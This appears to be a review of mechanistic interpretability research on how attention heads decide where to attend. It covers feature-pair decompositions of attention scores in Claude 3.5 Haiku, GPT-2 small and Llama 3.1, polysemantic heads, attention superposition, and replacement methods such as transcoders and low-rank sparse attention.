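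A sparse autoencoder also adds a constant vector to its sum of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the extra terms this adds to the attention score. If the head doesn't use position information, the terms that pair the key's constant with anything in the query are the same for every earlier position, so softmax cancels them. The terms that pair the query's constant with a feature in the key remain, and they make the head attend more to positions with that feature, whatever the current token is.

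The identity is exact for a simple attention layer but needs adjustments in practice. Autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream imperfectly, which leaves error terms. Many models rescale the stream before computing queries and keys, and researchers approximate this step as linear. If a model encodes position by rotating the queries and keys, the pair weights also depend on the distance between the two positions.

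### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to "Sally"

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's features contribute to other features and to the output on a particular prompt. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved between two positions but not why a head attended from one to the other.

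In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. For each link between two positions, they calculated each head's contribution by multiplying the strength of the source feature, how much of it the head's OV circuit turns into the target feature, and the attention weight. They then split the attention scores of the heads that contributed most into feature pairs and used steering to test whether those features mattered.

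In one prompt, the narrator always loved visiting Aunt Sally, and the next sentence ends after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which showed only that the model attended to the right word and copied it. The feature pairs showed why it attended there. The heads favour names in general, and the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

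To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in a selected set of heads. They made the change only inside the QK circuits, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence for feature matching, because the intervention changed only what the heads matched on.

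For this to work, the position of "Sally" must contain the information that "Aunt" came before it. In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head supplies this information by attending one token back, whatever the words are. In Haiku, the attention scores of the heads that carried "Aunt" to "Sally" came mostly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key. The second feature is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." Kamath and colleagues did not analyse the role of position, but position probably matters too, since a text can contain several people with titles and each name should receive the nearest one.

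Matching on titles and relatives is less general than matching identical tokens, but Haiku does both. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, as in an ordinary induction head, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features also match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little, so the head adds up two independent matches, like the two-feature head in the worked example. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a drastic simplification, since other pairs also contribute.

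Literal and looser forms of induction look very similar when written as feature pairs. In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for studying attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Haiku that responds to rhymes. From the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". The main query feature is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature is a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break just as a literal induction head copies a token, but the head matches words by sound instead of identity.

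### Opposites and multiple-choice answers

Haiku completes the French version of 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand" ("big"). An earlier graph had linked "small" features to "large" features, and researchers suspected that certain heads reverse meanings. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads was responsible for these links. "Opposite" features in the heads' queries and "adjective" features in their keys both contributed to the attention scores.

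Weakening the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely. The model instead began to predict "petit", the word for "small" in the prompt, and words with similar meanings, such as "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The attention of these heads therefore depends on whether the next word should be an opposite, as well as on the word "petit". The experiment doesn't explain how the heads turn "small" into "large", because that happens in the OV circuit and the feature pairs describe only the QK circuit.

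Another prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. To answer "B", the model has to attend to the tokens of the right option. In Luger and colleagues' summary, a query feature that signals the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question matches a key feature for "correct answer". The query's constant term also contributes, so the heads favour correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to choose an option.

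Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys for option B and, in further runs, added them to the keys for A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer support this mechanism. However, they could not fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for "1945" and for the end of World War II, but error terms hid much of the information that reached the option from other positions.

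The "correct answer" feature can't fully explain how language models answer multiple-choice questions. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that if the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the model from marking the right option as it processes the options. The same applies when a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, since whether the first hand wins depends on the second, which comes later.

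The post tests this on Llama 3 models. On a set of science questions, the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model answered 98.6% correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In all three combinations of model and question type in the main test, nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer in both formats. According to the post, the main mechanism is therefore probably not a "correct answer" feature.

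That inference is weaker than the argument from the causal mask. The same head could match one feature when the question comes first and another when it comes last, and a list of heads wouldn't show the difference, a limitation noted in the post. Luger and colleagues found that an answer-selecting head in Haiku also matches other feature pairs on ordinary text. The post's experiments also used different models. Their results limit how widely Kamath and colleagues' explanation applies but do not overturn the steering experiments behind it.

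### Checking an answer without computing it

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected the model to work out first that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

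A "plausible properties of things" feature led to the answer in the graph for "yellow", while a "discordant statements" feature led to it in the graph for "red". Both features received strong input from the position of "banana", but the information from that position did not clearly explain the different results. The graphs differed in which heads carried the information. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads, which do so when they don't.

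| Feature pair | Effect on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and banana | raises it | lowers it |
| red and banana | lowers it | raises it |

The comparison between the colour and "banana" therefore happens in the attention score. Once a head attends to "banana", its OV circuit adds either "plausible" or "discordant" to the colour's position, and later layers turn this into "Yes" or "No".

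In the prompt with "yellow", Kamath and colleagues weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads and strengthened one "red" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even when the adjustments were moderate. In other experiments, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer. But turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads required larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads.

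Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, people can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product because the number is far too big.

The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At the position of "23", the query contains a feature for numbers that are five apart. Combined with the "5" in the true sum, this feature raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score; combined with the "6" in the false sum, it does the opposite. Kamath and colleagues again found no clear sign that the model first calculates the correct sum, 23 or 24. The model seems to use its familiarity with sequences that go up in fives.

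The colour experiment is good evidence that Haiku can check a statement by comparing its parts directly, because changing that comparison changes the answer. The evidence that it doesn't compute the answer first is weaker, because a computed "yellow" or "24" could be in the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, or the model could use both methods. However, Kamath and colleagues cite work on open-source models that also found separate mechanisms for computing answers and checking them.

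The same heads handle both colours and sums, which suggests that they may compare properties in general. Their weights also support this. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, positive eigenvalues give a high score when two positions contain similar directions, and negative ones when they contain opposed directions. This result does not depend on the autoencoder's dictionary. However, colours and sums are only two kinds of statement, and Kamath and colleagues say that the range of properties these heads can check is still unknown.

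### Heads that compensate for each other

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads at once. They think they needed this many because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which supports this explanation.

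Freezing the other heads shows what the steered heads do without this compensation, but it puts the model in a state that might not occur on any real text.

The need to steer many heads also suggests that studying one head at a time may not be enough to explain attention. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report preliminary work on attention superposition, in which the model spreads one attention operation over several heads and each of those heads also takes part in other operations. If this is common, splitting one head's score only partly explains why the model attends to a position.

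### Contrastive covariance

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary might not contain the features that a head matches on. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no dictionary and no training. The researcher names a property, such as "is a fruit", and the method finds the directions in the head's queries and keys that the head uses to match that property.

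1. The researcher collects many queries and pairs each one with a key that matches it on the property and a key that doesn't. As far as possible, everything else stays the same.
2. For each pair, the method multiplies every component of the query by every component of the key, which gives a square table of products. It averages these tables over all matching pairs and, separately, over all non-matching pairs.
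3. It subtracts the non-matching average from the matching one. Any connection between queries and keys that has nothing to do with the property appears in both averages and cancels.
4. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the remaining table into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of importance. The number of pairs that accounts for 99% of the table's squared size is the property's rank.

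A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose queries and keys have two components, each either 1 or −1. The first represents the property, so it has the same sign in the query and a matching key and opposite signs in the query and a non-matching key. The second represents something else, which agrees between query and key 75% of the time in both cases. Its average product is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the two components vary independently, the averages and their difference are

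$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the first component remains. The property has rank 1, and the method has found its direction on both sides.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained a single attention head to find one of 16 items and report its label. Each item had a label and two hidden variables. The head received a selector with the same two variables as the target item, encoded differently. The head had 8 or 16 dimensions, and each variable took up 2 to 12 of them.

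When both variables fit in the head, the method recovered their ranks correctly. Lee and colleagues then swapped only the relevant parts of two items' keys. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one, while swapping random parts with the same number of dimensions moved much less.

When the variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer gave the right ranks. Even with enough dimensions, the head split a variable with several independent components into separate matches. A property that a researcher considers one feature may therefore be several features in the head's computation.

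### Categories, order and words in Llama 3.1

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They studied filter heads, which select list items of a given kind, and heads that connect an object with the box it is in. Models can do this by the order of the pairs or by the word in the question. In each test, they swapped only the parts of two keys that represent the property, as in the toy task.

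| Property | Rank in Llama 3.1 8B | Effect of exchanging it between two keys |
|---|---|---|
| Category, such as "fruit" | 1 for each category | moves much of the attention, but not all |
| Order of the pair | usually 2 or 3 | moves some of the attention |
| Word in the question | usually 9 or 10 | moves some of the attention |
| Order and word together | not measured | moves most of the attention |

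Random parts of the same size had much less effect for categories and almost none for order and words. This is direct evidence that the heads match on these properties. It also shows that a few directions account for much of the effect, which moving a whole query can't show. For "fruit", a single direction in the query matches a single direction in the key. When Lee and colleagues plotted the parts of the queries and keys that represent categories, a query for fruit lined up with the keys of fruits, a query for animals with the keys of animals, and so on.

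The order directions also seem to represent a place in the list rather than a particular object. The researchers found them using questions about one fixed object, and the directions still moved attention in questions about other objects. The rank stayed roughly constant once there were enough pairs. With nine pairs and only two or three dimensions, the places can't all have separate directions, which would fit Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models represent order only roughly.

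These experiments show what determines where the selected heads attend. They did not measure the model's answer, and other heads could still compensate before the model produces its output.

Lee and colleagues also calculated how much of an attention score the two properties account for. They split the query into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder, which splits the score in the same way. In one example, the word part contributed more than the order part, perhaps only because it has more dimensions. The order part also slightly raised the score of one wrong box, and the word part did the same for another. Softmax can hide such errors. The remainder contributed some of the score too. It could represent further properties, but the method can't identify them unless a researcher proposes them.

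### Extracting rules from heads

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each head's behaviour on any text with a list of readable rules, whereas Kamath and colleagues explained particular answers and Lee and colleagues tested particular properties. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small. For each output feature, they looked for pairs of input features that turn it on or off.

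An output feature activates when a head attends to a position whose value vector promotes that feature. A rule therefore needs both a strong pair weight in the QK circuit and a suitable effect in the OV circuit. Friedman and colleagues describe three types of rule.

| Type | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | a Canadian city, then later "speaks", promotes "English" | the query for "speaks" matches the city, whose value promotes "English" |
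| Absence | "Montreal", then later "speaks", suppresses "English" | "Montreal" draws attention away from words that promote "English" |
| Counting | a feature responds more strongly the more often "games" has occurred | the head spreads its attention over all occurrences |

The skip-gram rules extend the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models by using features in place of single tokens. To find the rules, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features that most promoted a given output feature and, for each, the 100 query features with the largest pair weights. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by how much each pair affected the output feature on a small sample of text. A list of rules predicts that the output feature is active if any pair in the list occurs in the text.

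Some output features need only one rule. One first-layer feature, which activates on "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then", depends almost entirely on "If" followed later by "then". Another first-layer feature, which responds to texts about cars, needs a longer list of rules, including "vehicle" followed by "cruise". Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. In higher layers, predictions were generally less accurate and needed more rules.

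Friedman and colleagues used a fairly easy test. They compared the positions where a feature was most active with random positions where it was inactive, so the test contained few texts that resemble the active examples but don't activate the feature. They acknowledge that this favours rules that predict activity too often. The test also ignored how active the feature was.

A list of 100 rules is mixed evidence for structured computation. If each rule links particular words, the head has learned associations, even if the list predicts its output well. A rule about Canadian cities is more general because it covers every city that activates the feature. But neither kind of rule works like an induction head, which applies a single operation to any token.

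### Why simple word pairs are not enough

Absence rules are common, and they would be hard to find by looking only at texts where a feature is active. One feature in the first layer usually responds to "com" at the end of a web address because the head attends from "com" to the "://" near the beginning. The feature is suppressed if the address contains "twitter". The value at "twitter" has almost no effect on the feature, but "twitter" has a higher pair weight with "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), so it draws attention away from "://".

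For example, if "://" scored 3 and "twitter" scored 4, softmax would give them 27% and 73% of the weight they share. The contribution from "://" would fall by almost three quarters, even though its own score had not changed.

Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor of this kind for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and distractors became more common in higher layers. Depending on the layer, between 5% and 25% of the texts with a skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor. To check that distractors cause the suppression, they placed one to four copies of a distracting word in front of texts that activated first-layer features. The features became weaker as more copies were added.

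Counting rules break a different assumption, that a head attends to one matching token and ignores the others. A head can count if it also gives weight to a start token. Suppose that, before normalization, the start token has a weight of 10 and each "games" has a weight of 1. The share of attention on "games" then rises from 9% for one occurrence to 33% for five. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that behaves like a counter for "games", but they reported only a few such rules and did not measure how common they are.

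In higher layers, the input features are outputs of earlier layers, so a rule in terms of words has to include the rules behind each input and quickly becomes long. A list of word patterns also leaves out how feed-forward layers change the features between attention layers. A rule with one feature on each side can't express a dependence on position either. For example, "if" might match "then" only when the two are close together.

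The feature that attracts a head's attention may differ from the feature that the head copies. For example, if a head responds to an adjective in the previous position, its QK circuit may match only the position, while its OV circuit carries the information that the word is an adjective. Friedman and colleagues searched for features that both attract attention and are copied, so they could have missed rules of this kind.

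### What a list of feature pairs leaves out

All these methods depend on a choice of features. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the residual stream with few active features, so its features may not be the units a head uses. It may divide one property among several features or miss it. Friedman and colleagues suggest learning the input and output features together, or training autoencoders directly on queries and keys. With contrastive covariance, the researcher chooses the property, so the method can confirm that a head matches on it but can't discover other properties.

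Even a perfect dictionary would directly explain only the scores, not the attention pattern. In the worked example at the start, the first token scored 3 in both cases, from the same feature pair, but its weight fell from 50% to 5%. The drop came from a match at the other token, so it can't be explained by the first token's score alone. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that determine how attention is divided among the tokens.

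*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduces relative attention, a measure of how much more a head attends to one token than to the others on average. Franco and Crovella then look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest part of the residual stream, without which the head wouldn't have attended to that token.

A correct breakdown of several examples can also suggest a rule that is too broad. Haiku splits the year 1776 into two tokens, "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second part of a year to the first. In individual examples, a feature for the three final digits matched a feature for "1", which suggested that the head would attend this way for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to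 1986.

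## What the same heads do across ordinary text

Researchers usually choose a set of prompts for a task, look for the attention heads that affect the answer, and name each head after what it does on those prompts, as with the name-mover heads in GPT-2. The name can be wrong even when the experiment is right about the head's effect, because the prompts cover only some of the situations in which the head is active. For example, if the only capitalised words in the prompts are names, a head that attends to capitalised words will look like one that attends to names.

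If a head's label is right, it should also fit the passages where the head is most active in general text that wasn't selected for a particular task. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on such text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer, estimated how much each head contributes to each feature, and inspected by hand the ten features most strongly attributed to each head.

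All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they perform several unrelated behaviours. This figure depends on human judgement about which features are related, and an autoencoder can produce misleading features, so the team checked one head in layer 10 without the autoencoder. The head seemed to copy digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They built a set of texts for each task and ablated the heads in that layer one at a time. Removing this head hurt performance the most on both sets.

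The survey also found that one of the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small needs a longer match than the other. On random tokens, that head's induction score was below 0.3 when only one token matched and rose above 0.7 with longer matches, while the other head scored 0.7 with one. Kissane and colleagues also took real texts of the form "A B C … A B" and changed one A, so that only B still matched. Average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in the head that needs a longer match, but was still 0.43 in the other.

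### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues built the tool HeadVis to make such surveys easier. It shows the texts on which a head attends most strongly, the tokens that most often send and receive its attention, and the feature pairs behind any single score. Researchers can also enter their own sentences. The four heads that Luger and colleagues describe are instructive examples rather than a random sample, so they don't show how common each kind of head is.

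The rhyme head, which matches words by sound but copies literally, also does ordinary induction. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, family relations, or the first items of two lists. In Haiku, induction heads in early layers often match identical tokens, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely. The usual induction score counts only identical tokens, so it misses much of what the middle-layer heads do.

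Another head was known to help track line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one, using the output of character-counting heads in the layer before. On general text, it also attended from the end of a split word to the beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and it is also the head that links the two parts of a year, for years up to 1986.

Split words and split years seem to be separate behaviours, although in both cases the head joins two pieces of a unit. Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs and used principal component analysis to plot them along the directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The limit at 1986 also counts against a single rule, because a rule for joining pieces would have no obvious reason to stop there. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head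 is polysemantic, but they treat the plots as a source of hypotheses, since vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score.

The third head selects the right option in a multiple-choice question, as the steering experiments on "correct answer" features had indicated. But none of the surveyed texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, so the plots showed no sign of separate behaviours.

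The feature pairs were more informative. Luger and colleagues looked at a multiple-choice question, a text that assigns sentiment labels and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the OV circuit copied it. The features were different each time, so the head could be performing one operation on many kinds of content, or many operations that happen to follow the same template.

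To distinguish these possibilities, they passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and checked which other features ended up close to it. The nearest ones marked relevant content of other kinds, so the key matrix maps these features close together even though their directions in the residual stream are nearly unrelated. In the line-width head, a feature for years ended up close only to other features for years.

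Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, fairly general function. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the head precise enough to test. This is a serious gap, since "relevant content" is so broad that it is hard to think of an example that would contradict it.

### A head that attends to what does not belong

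The fourth head is active mostly on places, along with some people and sports teams. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

A systematic test used 185 generated sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in a certain country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, attention from the country was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

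They then looked for the cause in the head's queries and keys. They computed a query for each country and a key for each city from short phrases, then subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key. They compared queries with keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

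A simplified example shows why this is enough to pick out the foreign city. Suppose the country is France and the list contains four French cities and Oslo. The head has a pair weight of −3 for "French" in both the query and the key, and zero for every other pair. If each feature has a strength of 1, the French cities score −3 and Oslo scores 0. After softmax, Oslo receives 83% of the attention on the five cities and each French city about 4%. The head can pick out Oslo without a feature for "foreign", because suppressing the French cities leaves Oslo with most of the attention. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

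The same mechanism helped explain a puzzling case from ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pair that contributed most was "Ivory Coast" in the query and "Zambian" in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at the position of "a", so the tokens alone could not explain the attention.

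Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, lowered it to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. A mismatch therefore raises the head's attention, but it can't explain why the figure for Ivory Coast was more than three times that median, since the other countries aren't Zambia either. The roles also differ from those in the test sentences, because here the country is the item that doesn't fit instead of attending to it.

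Luger and colleagues say they have probably found only part of what this head does with places. Some of the texts that activate it most aren't about places, and in others it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98% result measures how well the rule predicts the head's attention in sentences written to test the rule, not how much of the head's activity on ordinary text the rule covers. Task-based names have the same problem.

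### Why a head may be the wrong unit

The line-width head shows one reason to look for units smaller than a head. A description of the whole head would have to list three largely unrelated behaviours, each of which might be simple to describe separately.

A polysemantic neuron in a feed-forward layer always writes along the same direction in the residual stream, so later layers need other neurons to tell which of its meanings applies. But a polysemantic head can write the outputs of its different behaviours along different directions, so that later layers can tell them apart from that head's output alone. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. They don't know whether this is true of the line-width head.

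Attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads that also do other things, would make single heads misleading in a different way. Each head's attention pattern would reflect several operations at once, and no head would show the whole of any operation. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real large language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to make out in any single head but clear when researchers look at a few heads together. A group of heads would not qualify if each did a part of a larger job that could be understood on its own.

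The closest published case uses a much smaller language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the pieces so that only a few should matter for any given token, and removing any combination of the others should change the output little. A piece of a query or key matrix can span all six heads in a layer, so the method does not depend on heads being the right units.

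In one layer, a single head fits the usual description of a previous-token head, but other heads also attend substantially to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query piece and one key piece produce much of this attention in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces in the layer had very little effect. This is good evidence that a real, though tiny, language model can spread one behaviour over several heads.

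Attention to recent tokens is easy to see in the individual heads, so it falls short of what Luger and colleagues are looking for. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the word "superposition" here, reserving it for layers that spread operations over a smaller number of heads. Their account of the model is also incomplete. When they kept only the pieces their method had marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training.

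### Matching that needs many dimensions

Even a unit with a single function may be hard to describe if it matches on many dimensions at once. A head needs more than one dimension, for example, to match each of several names with its own earlier occurrence. If it had only one, every query and key would be a single number, and the score would be their product. The key with the largest number would win for every positive query and the key with the smallest for every negative query, so only two names could ever come first, however many the text contained.

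With two dimensions, the keys can point in different directions around a circle, so each name can match itself best. But the keys of 100 evenly spaced names would be less than 4 degrees apart, so a perfect match would score only about 0.2% higher than its nearest neighbour. A head with 64 or 128 dimensions can keep the names much further apart, but then no short list of directions describes what it matches.

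Lee and colleagues needed only one direction for a category such as "fruit", but 9 or 10 for the word in a question. Luger and colleagues think most behaviours might fit in two to six dimensions, which researchers could probably handle, or that some might need nearly all of a head's dimensions. They suggest the answer-selection head may need nearly all of its dimensions.

### Replacing heads with smaller units

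Three methods train a large set of small units to reproduce what an attention layer does. Kissane and colleagues used attention-output autoencoders, Jermyn and colleagues developed multi-token transcoders, and *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced low-rank sparse attention. In all three, each unit writes along a single direction, so a polysemantic head's behaviours can end up in separate units, and a behaviour spread over several heads can end up in one. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the attention weights.

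| Method | What a unit does | Where the attention weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | detects one feature in the combined output of the heads | the original heads, before the autoencoder is applied |
| Multi-token transcoder | reads a feature at one position and writes a direction at another | a fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns, learned for each unit |
| Low-rank sparse attention | acts as a small head that copies along one direction | new query and key matrices, each shared by a group of units |

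Kissane and colleagues looked at 30 random autoencoder features from each layer of GPT-2 small and could interpret about 80% of them. When they replaced a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept between 76% and 99% of the benefit it gets from that output, depending on the layer. But this kind of autoencoder takes as input only what the heads have already gathered. It can show that a layer passed on the word "board", and which heads and positions the word came from, but not why the heads attended to those positions.

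A multi-token transcoder models how information moves between positions. If a unit gives half its weight to each of two heads, and one head attends to a word with a weight of 0.8 and the other with 0.4, the unit moves its feature from that word with a weight of 0.6. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such units on a model with 18 layers. One unit attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s.

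Jermyn and colleagues used the method to test for attention superposition by training a second version in which each unit could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy, and its units more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They consider this moderate evidence that behaviours are spread over heads. Redundancy could explain part of the difference, because units limited to one head would also do worse in a model with several similar induction heads. The comparison is therefore not the confirmed example that Luger and colleagues ask for.

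Another experiment suggests that some behaviours also span layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same overall error. A method that analyses one layer at a time can't capture a behaviour that spans layers as a single unit.

Low-rank sparse attention is the only one of the three that learns its own queries and keys. Pythia-160M has 12 heads per layer, while He and colleagues' version for that model has about 6,000 small units per layer, of which 64 are active at any token. Many of the units are narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from two of the original induction heads.

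In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found units that each detect a rough property of a number in a sum. For "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so the units together identify it even though none of them represents 36 alone.

They also estimated how many of the original heads each unit in Pythia draws on. In their detailed analysis, about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. Elsewhere, the paper reports that about a quarter of the units are spread over several heads, so the exact share is uncertain. These figures describe learned units, and the method could have combined two separate behaviours that often occur together into one unit.

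In one test, the method's output missed about 11% of the variation in the original layer's output, and most of the units were never active. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, which may mean that the matching needs many dimensions. Groups of 64 units in Pythia share query and key matrices to save parameters, which makes it difficult to read one unit's matching rule separately from the others'.

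All three methods can also make a general operation look like a list of special cases. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "the next word is 'board', by induction", each for a different token, and the unit for "you" is similar. An induction head produces this whole list with one operation, even though the list resembles a store of word associations. Luger and colleagues think behaviours like induction might be easier to understand as single units that write along many directions. The choice of unit matters when judging whether attention is structured, because very small units can hide the evidence for generality.

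Another approach starts from a head's own matrices instead of training a replacement. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that naming heads after tasks produces an ever-growing list of names that doesn't show how the heads are related. They apply singular value decomposition to each head's QK and OV matrices and treat the resulting directions as channels, which pass information between two tokens only if both tokens activate them. An automated system then describes what each direction responds to, so a polysemantic head can have several descriptions. A single channel can still mix several features, because singular value decomposition always finds directions at right angles within a matrix, while features in superposition are not at right angles.

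Jermyn and colleagues tried to break attention patterns into parts. They trained query features and key features in pairs, so that each query feature could match only its own partner, and added up the matches to predict where a head attends. With one dimension per pair, they could not closely reproduce the original patterns using a reasonably small number of active features. In almost every version, roughly a thousand pairs contributed nearly all of the predicted attention, however many other pairs there were. These thousand or so pairs performed induction, including looser forms that matched surnames or syllables beginning with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that pairs of single directions cannot capture how attention patterns form, and they have turned to pairs with more dimensions.

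## Models with fixed, random or sparse attention

Ablating a few heads shows whether a model needs them for a particular task. To find out how much a model depends on selective attention overall, researchers change how all or most of its heads get their attention weights. These experiments test whether the weights have to depend on the text, whether training has to shape them, and whether each token has to attend to many others.

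| Design | Do the weights depend on the text? | Does training shape the weights? | Are most connections in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | yes | yes | yes |
| One average pattern per head | no | yes | yes |
| Random query and key matrices | yes | only through the residual stream | yes |
| Random weights | no | no | yes |
| Sparse attention | yes | yes | no |

A model can do well with random query and key matrices but fail when its attention weights don't depend on the text, so a result for one design is weak evidence about the others.

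### Averaging the attention patterns

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether trained models need attention weights that depend on the input. They averaged each head's attention patterns over many texts and used that average for every text. If a head attends from the fifth token to the second in half of the texts and to the fourth in the other half, its average pattern gives both tokens a weight of 0.5 in every text, so the head can no longer select one based on the text. A head that always attends to the previous token is unaffected. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) notes that a fixed pattern still mixes the values of the current text, so positions still receive information from each other.

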